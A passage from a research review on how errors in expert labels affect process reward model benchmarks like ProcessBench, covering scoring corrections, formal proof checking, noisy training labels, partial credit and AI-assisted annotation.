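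The corrections raised the scores of seven models by 8 to 12 percentage points without changing their ranking. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent and from third place to first. These gains may be too large, because the auditors used answers from several models as evidence and so were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models contradicted it than when they reproduced it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam by reviewing questions that no more than one model had answered correctly. That method would also miss a wrong key that most models agreed with.

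Worked solutions were less reliable than answers. Among the questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, invalid solutions outnumbered valid ones, and 66 percent of the mathematics solutions were invalid. An annotator who trusts an invalid solution could mark the first step that correctly departs from it as an error.

### What a computer-checked proof can settle

A proof checker such as Lean doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If Lean accepts a formal proof, the statement follows from the stated assumptions. But a reasoning trace is prose, and whoever translates it into a formal proof may correct errors in it along the way.

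In Proof 4 from the experiments with mathematicians, for example, line 2 assumes what the proof should show. A translator could justify that line with the theorem about primes that the proof never mentions. Lean would then accept the line, but only because the translator had supplied the missing argument.

Lean could also confirm that line 4 is false by checking the counterexample n = 3. But the first error could still be either line 2 or line 4, depending on whether the author was allowed to leave the theorem unstated.

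A stricter method is to translate each step separately and have a program derive it from the earlier steps without using other theorems. Someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable by choosing which small inferences the program may make. If the program finds no derivation, the step may be false or the program may not have searched well enough, and only a proof that the step is false settles the matter. The translation can also be wrong, as when Lean code for OpenAI's papers covered a corollary instead of the main theorem.

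A translator may have to add many steps to a textbook proof. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for missing steps in textbook proofs and write them out. They kept 174,431 missing steps, compared with 205,861 items taken directly from the books' proofs. The models may have exaggerated some of the gaps, but a strict formal check would still reject many proofs that mathematicians accept.

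Formal checking is most useful for confirming that a suspected false statement is false, and for producing labels in areas where steps are easy to translate into formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses it to label steps for training reward models, partly because human labels are expensive and annotators struggle to agree. These labels are reliable for the formal steps, but a model trained on them still has to learn to judge prose.

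### How wrong labels distort scores

Researchers score a locator, meaning a person or model that names the first error, by how often it matches the reference standard. Suppose the labels for a set of ten-step traces are right 65 percent of the time, the accuracy that the earlier formula gave for one annotator in Yeadon's pilot. If a locator is right with probability t, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators' and evenly spread, its expected score is

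score = 0.65t + 0.35(1 − t)/9

The first term covers traces on which both are right, and the second covers traces on which both are wrong and happen to choose the same one of the nine wrong steps. A locator that is right 80 percent of the time scores about 53 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores about 59 percent.

| Locator | Truly right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| makes independent mistakes | 80% | 53% |
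| makes independent mistakes | 90% | 59% |
| makes no mistakes | 100% | 65% |
| copies every label, right or wrong | 65% | 100% |

A true difference of 10 points shrinks to about 6. To tell the first two locators apart using separate sets of traces, researchers would need about five times as many traces as with perfect labels. Most benchmarks combine several annotators' judgments, so their labels are probably more accurate than this. With labels that are right 90 percent of the time, the same two locators would score 72 and 81 percent.

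If researchers know how accurate the labels are, they can reverse the calculation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula

true accuracy = (score − α)/(s − α)

where s is the chance that the human label gives credit for a right answer and α is the chance that it gives credit for a wrong one. Here s is 0.65 and α is 0.35/9, or about 0.04, so a score of 59 percent becomes 90 percent again.

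The correction fails if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose a model copies half of the wrong labels and makes no other mistakes. It is right 82.5 percent of the time and agrees with the labels equally often, while a perfect locator agrees with them only 65 percent of the time. Choosing the model that agrees most with the labels would therefore select the worse one. This could happen if the model trained on labels from the same annotators, or if people and models both tend to mark the step where a wrong answer first appears.

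### Training on noisy labels

Random labeling mistakes are less harmful in training than consistent ones. If annotators wrongly reject 5 percent of sound steps at random, a well-trained reward model will rate sound steps 95 percent likely to be correct, and its scores will still separate them from clearly wrong steps. But multiplying the step probabilities to score a whole solution, as Lightman and colleagues did, would give a sound ten-step solution a score of 0.60 and a sound twenty-step one 0.36. If annotators instead reject one kind of sound step every time, the model will learn to reject it too, and more data labeled the same way won't help.

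Automatic labels also have systematic errors. The most common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue the solution several times from a step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. This method can pass a false step if the model later corrects itself, or fail a sound step if the model can't finish the problem. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way. The labels matched on only 79 percent of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct the bias in favor of false steps that a model later repairs.

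Yang and colleagues also compared reward models trained on three kinds of labels. Each model chose the best of 64 solutions to each problem. The step labels for the test came from human annotation and checks by OpenAI's o1 model.

| Source of training labels | Right answers chosen, MATH | Right answers chosen, AIME 2024 | F1 on individual steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| people (PRM800K) | 71.2% | 13.3% | 0.758 |
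| Monte Carlo estimation | 75.8% | 23.3% | 0.758 |
| AI judge | 81.6% | 26.7% | 0.828 |

This doesn't show that AI judges label steps better than people do. The AI judge labeled long solutions in which the model often corrected itself, like those in the test, while PRM800K contains older and simpler solutions. The first and last rows also differ by just four problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. The comparison between the two automatic methods is fairer because they labeled the same solutions. The reward model chose a right answer 78.6 percent of the time with the AI judge's labels, versus 76.0 percent with Monte Carlo labels.

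Human labels look better when the test is to find the first error. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench scores of 56.5 for a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K and 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels. The two models differ in other ways, but the result makes sense because Monte Carlo labels measure whether the model can still reach a right answer. That helps with choosing solutions but not with finding a mistake that the model could later repair.

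Useful training signals don't require expert labels. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had a language model label the steps in 31,728 attempts to answer questions by searching documents. Using the resulting reward model to train a question-answering system raised its share of exactly right answers from 32.7 to 34.5 percent. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used no step labels and beat an AI judge on ProcessBench by 8 to 14 points, depending on the source of the problems, though the test itself still relied on experts' labels. As automatic training methods improve, expert labels may matter more for testing than for training.

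Nobody seems to have trained the same model on the same solutions, once with expert labels and once with automatic ones. That would be the clearest way to find out what expert labels add.

### Do wrong labels now limit the scores?

ProcessBench's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on erroneous solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by always reporting an error or never reporting one. In the November 2026 table by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini has the top score, 87.9. The best reward model, their own GPRM-14B, scores 75.8. The general-purpose models in the table all date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

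The voting record published by Zheng and colleagues can be used to compare o1-mini with the experts on the erroneous solutions. The middle two columns of this table are estimates based on the number of solutions that needed a fourth or fifth expert.

| Source of problems | Two experts agreed with each other | Experts agreed with the final label | o1-mini agreed with the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
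| GSM8K | 82% | 90% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 77% | 87% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73% | 85% | 80.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 70% | 83% | 74.8% |

Another expert would probably have matched the labels less often than the experts whose votes decided them, but more often than two experts matched each other. o1-mini's rate falls between those two rates on all four sources, so it matches the labels about as often as another expert probably would, although that doesn't mean it is equally accurate.

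At that level, a few points' difference between two models could come from doubtful labels. But wrong labels can't explain most of the low scores. GPRM-14B found the labeled error in only 62.3 percent of the erroneous GSM8K solutions, where experts agreed far more often than that.

The scores for *Hard2Verify* leave more room for improvement, but they are from October 2025. The best model, GPT-5, scored 89.5 at judging whether a whole solution was correct and 69.7 at finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker models accepted nearly every step, which is a fault in the models rather than the labels. Without an independent agreement rate for the annotators, nobody can tell how much of GPT-5's shortfall comes from the labels.

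Scores on agent runs are lower. The best method in Zhang's comparison on Agent Error Bench found the earliest error in 54 percent of runs. In physics, Yeadon and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Fable 5, without giving it the answers. It flagged 73 percent of flawed traces and passed 96 percent of sound ones, but these figures don't measure whether it located the first error.

Some disagreements with the labels are about how strict to be. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 95 proofs that the benchmark counts as valid, and the paper attributes 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. If GPT-5.5 rejected a proof for a real gap that the graders chose to tolerate, a stricter benchmark would count that rejection as correct. But GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs, so it was not simply stricter than the graders.

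Repeated checking can make an AI grader stricter too. Fang and colleagues accepted a solution only if none of eight AI reviews found a serious error. If each review independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a sound solution, this rule would reject 34 percent of sound solutions.

### Accepting more than one answer

Benchmarks could list every step that an expert could defend as the first error, since Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighboring steps were often both defensible. This would also reward guessing less than giving credit for any nearby step. In a ten-step solution, a random guess has a 20 percent chance of matching one of two listed steps, but usually a 30 percent chance of matching the labeled step or one of its neighbors. There is little evidence yet on whether experts would agree on such a list.

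When Yeadon and colleagues also accepted steps next to the labeled one, the average score of AI monitors working without the answer rose by 11 points, but random placement would have raised it by 14. After correction for chance, the score was almost the same with the wider window (0.201) as for exact matches (0.199), so near-miss credit didn't reveal skill that exact matching had missed. It may still be useful when a person will read the surrounding steps anyway.

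Merging grades is a similar remedy. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, collected 1,000 expert gradings of proofs for testing AI graders and reduced the eight possible marks to four categories. This removes small disagreements within a category, but a one-point difference can still move a proof near a boundary into another category.

### Keeping disagreements and discarded items

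A benchmark can also keep every expert's label. If three experts chose step 4 and two chose step 5, a locator that chose step 5 could get 0.4 of a point instead of zero. The locator's average score over many traces then measures how often it agrees with a randomly chosen expert, as in the rescoring test for LongRCA Bench.

Partial credit is fair when experts choose different steps and both choices are defensible, but it also gives credit for oversights. If two of five experts miss an error that the other three can prove, an answer of "no error" shouldn't earn 0.4. To distinguish these cases, benchmarks would need to keep the experts' reasons as well as their votes. Even without reasons, a range for each error rate, like the one Uesato and colleagues gave, shows readers how much a result depends on the raters.

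Publishing discarded items would show what a benchmark leaves out. ProcessBench and *LSR-Ben* dropped the solutions that an audit of difficult cases would need most. Zhai and colleagues instead published their 689 uncertain questions, with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Lightman and colleagues released all 1,085,590 of their step labels, including those collected for quality control, which outsiders could use to study labelers' mistakes.

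### Planted errors

Planted errors come closest to measuring how often experts are right, but a precise estimate takes many traces. In the earlier example, a locator scored 59 percent against labels that were right 65 percent of the time. If researchers had estimated the 65 percent from 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be 13 points either way, and the locator's true accuracy could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent. With 500 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 84 and 97 percent.

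Planted errors also have to resemble natural ones. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into scientific papers, then filtered the errors, which removed almost all the implementation errors. A test that lacks a type of error can't show how often people miss it. People also still have to judge whether a model has identified the planted error, and the annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 such judgments.

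### AI assistance and deference

AI models can help annotators find oversights, and the best evidence comes from image labeling. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), researchers relabeling the ImageNet collection found that people and AI models worked better together than either did alone. New questions kept exposing unclear cases, so the researchers had to change the rules during the work and go back over images they had already labeled. They had expected good instructions and trained annotators to be enough.

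People may defer to the AI, though, and AI judges make consistent mistakes. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 percent. An annotator who deferred to that model would accept many flawed proofs, and two annotators who did so would agree.

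AI can influence experts even if they never see its verdict. In the same study, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the grading guides and was also one of the judges. Experts revised the guides to match their own standards, but some of the model's criteria may have remained. That could bring the experts' grades closer to GPT-5.2 Pro's.

It is safest for experts to label each trace before they see any AI output, then record whether they change their minds after seeing it and why. This costs more than having experts correct AI labels. Zhao and colleagues reduced the cost by having two models label each trace and choosing the type of human review based on whether the models agreed. They used models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely, but both models can still miss the same error.

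Reviewers should also check a random sample of traces where the AI and the existing label agree. If they check only disagreements, each correction can only bring the labels closer to the AI's answers, and mistakes that people and the AI share will stay in the benchmark.
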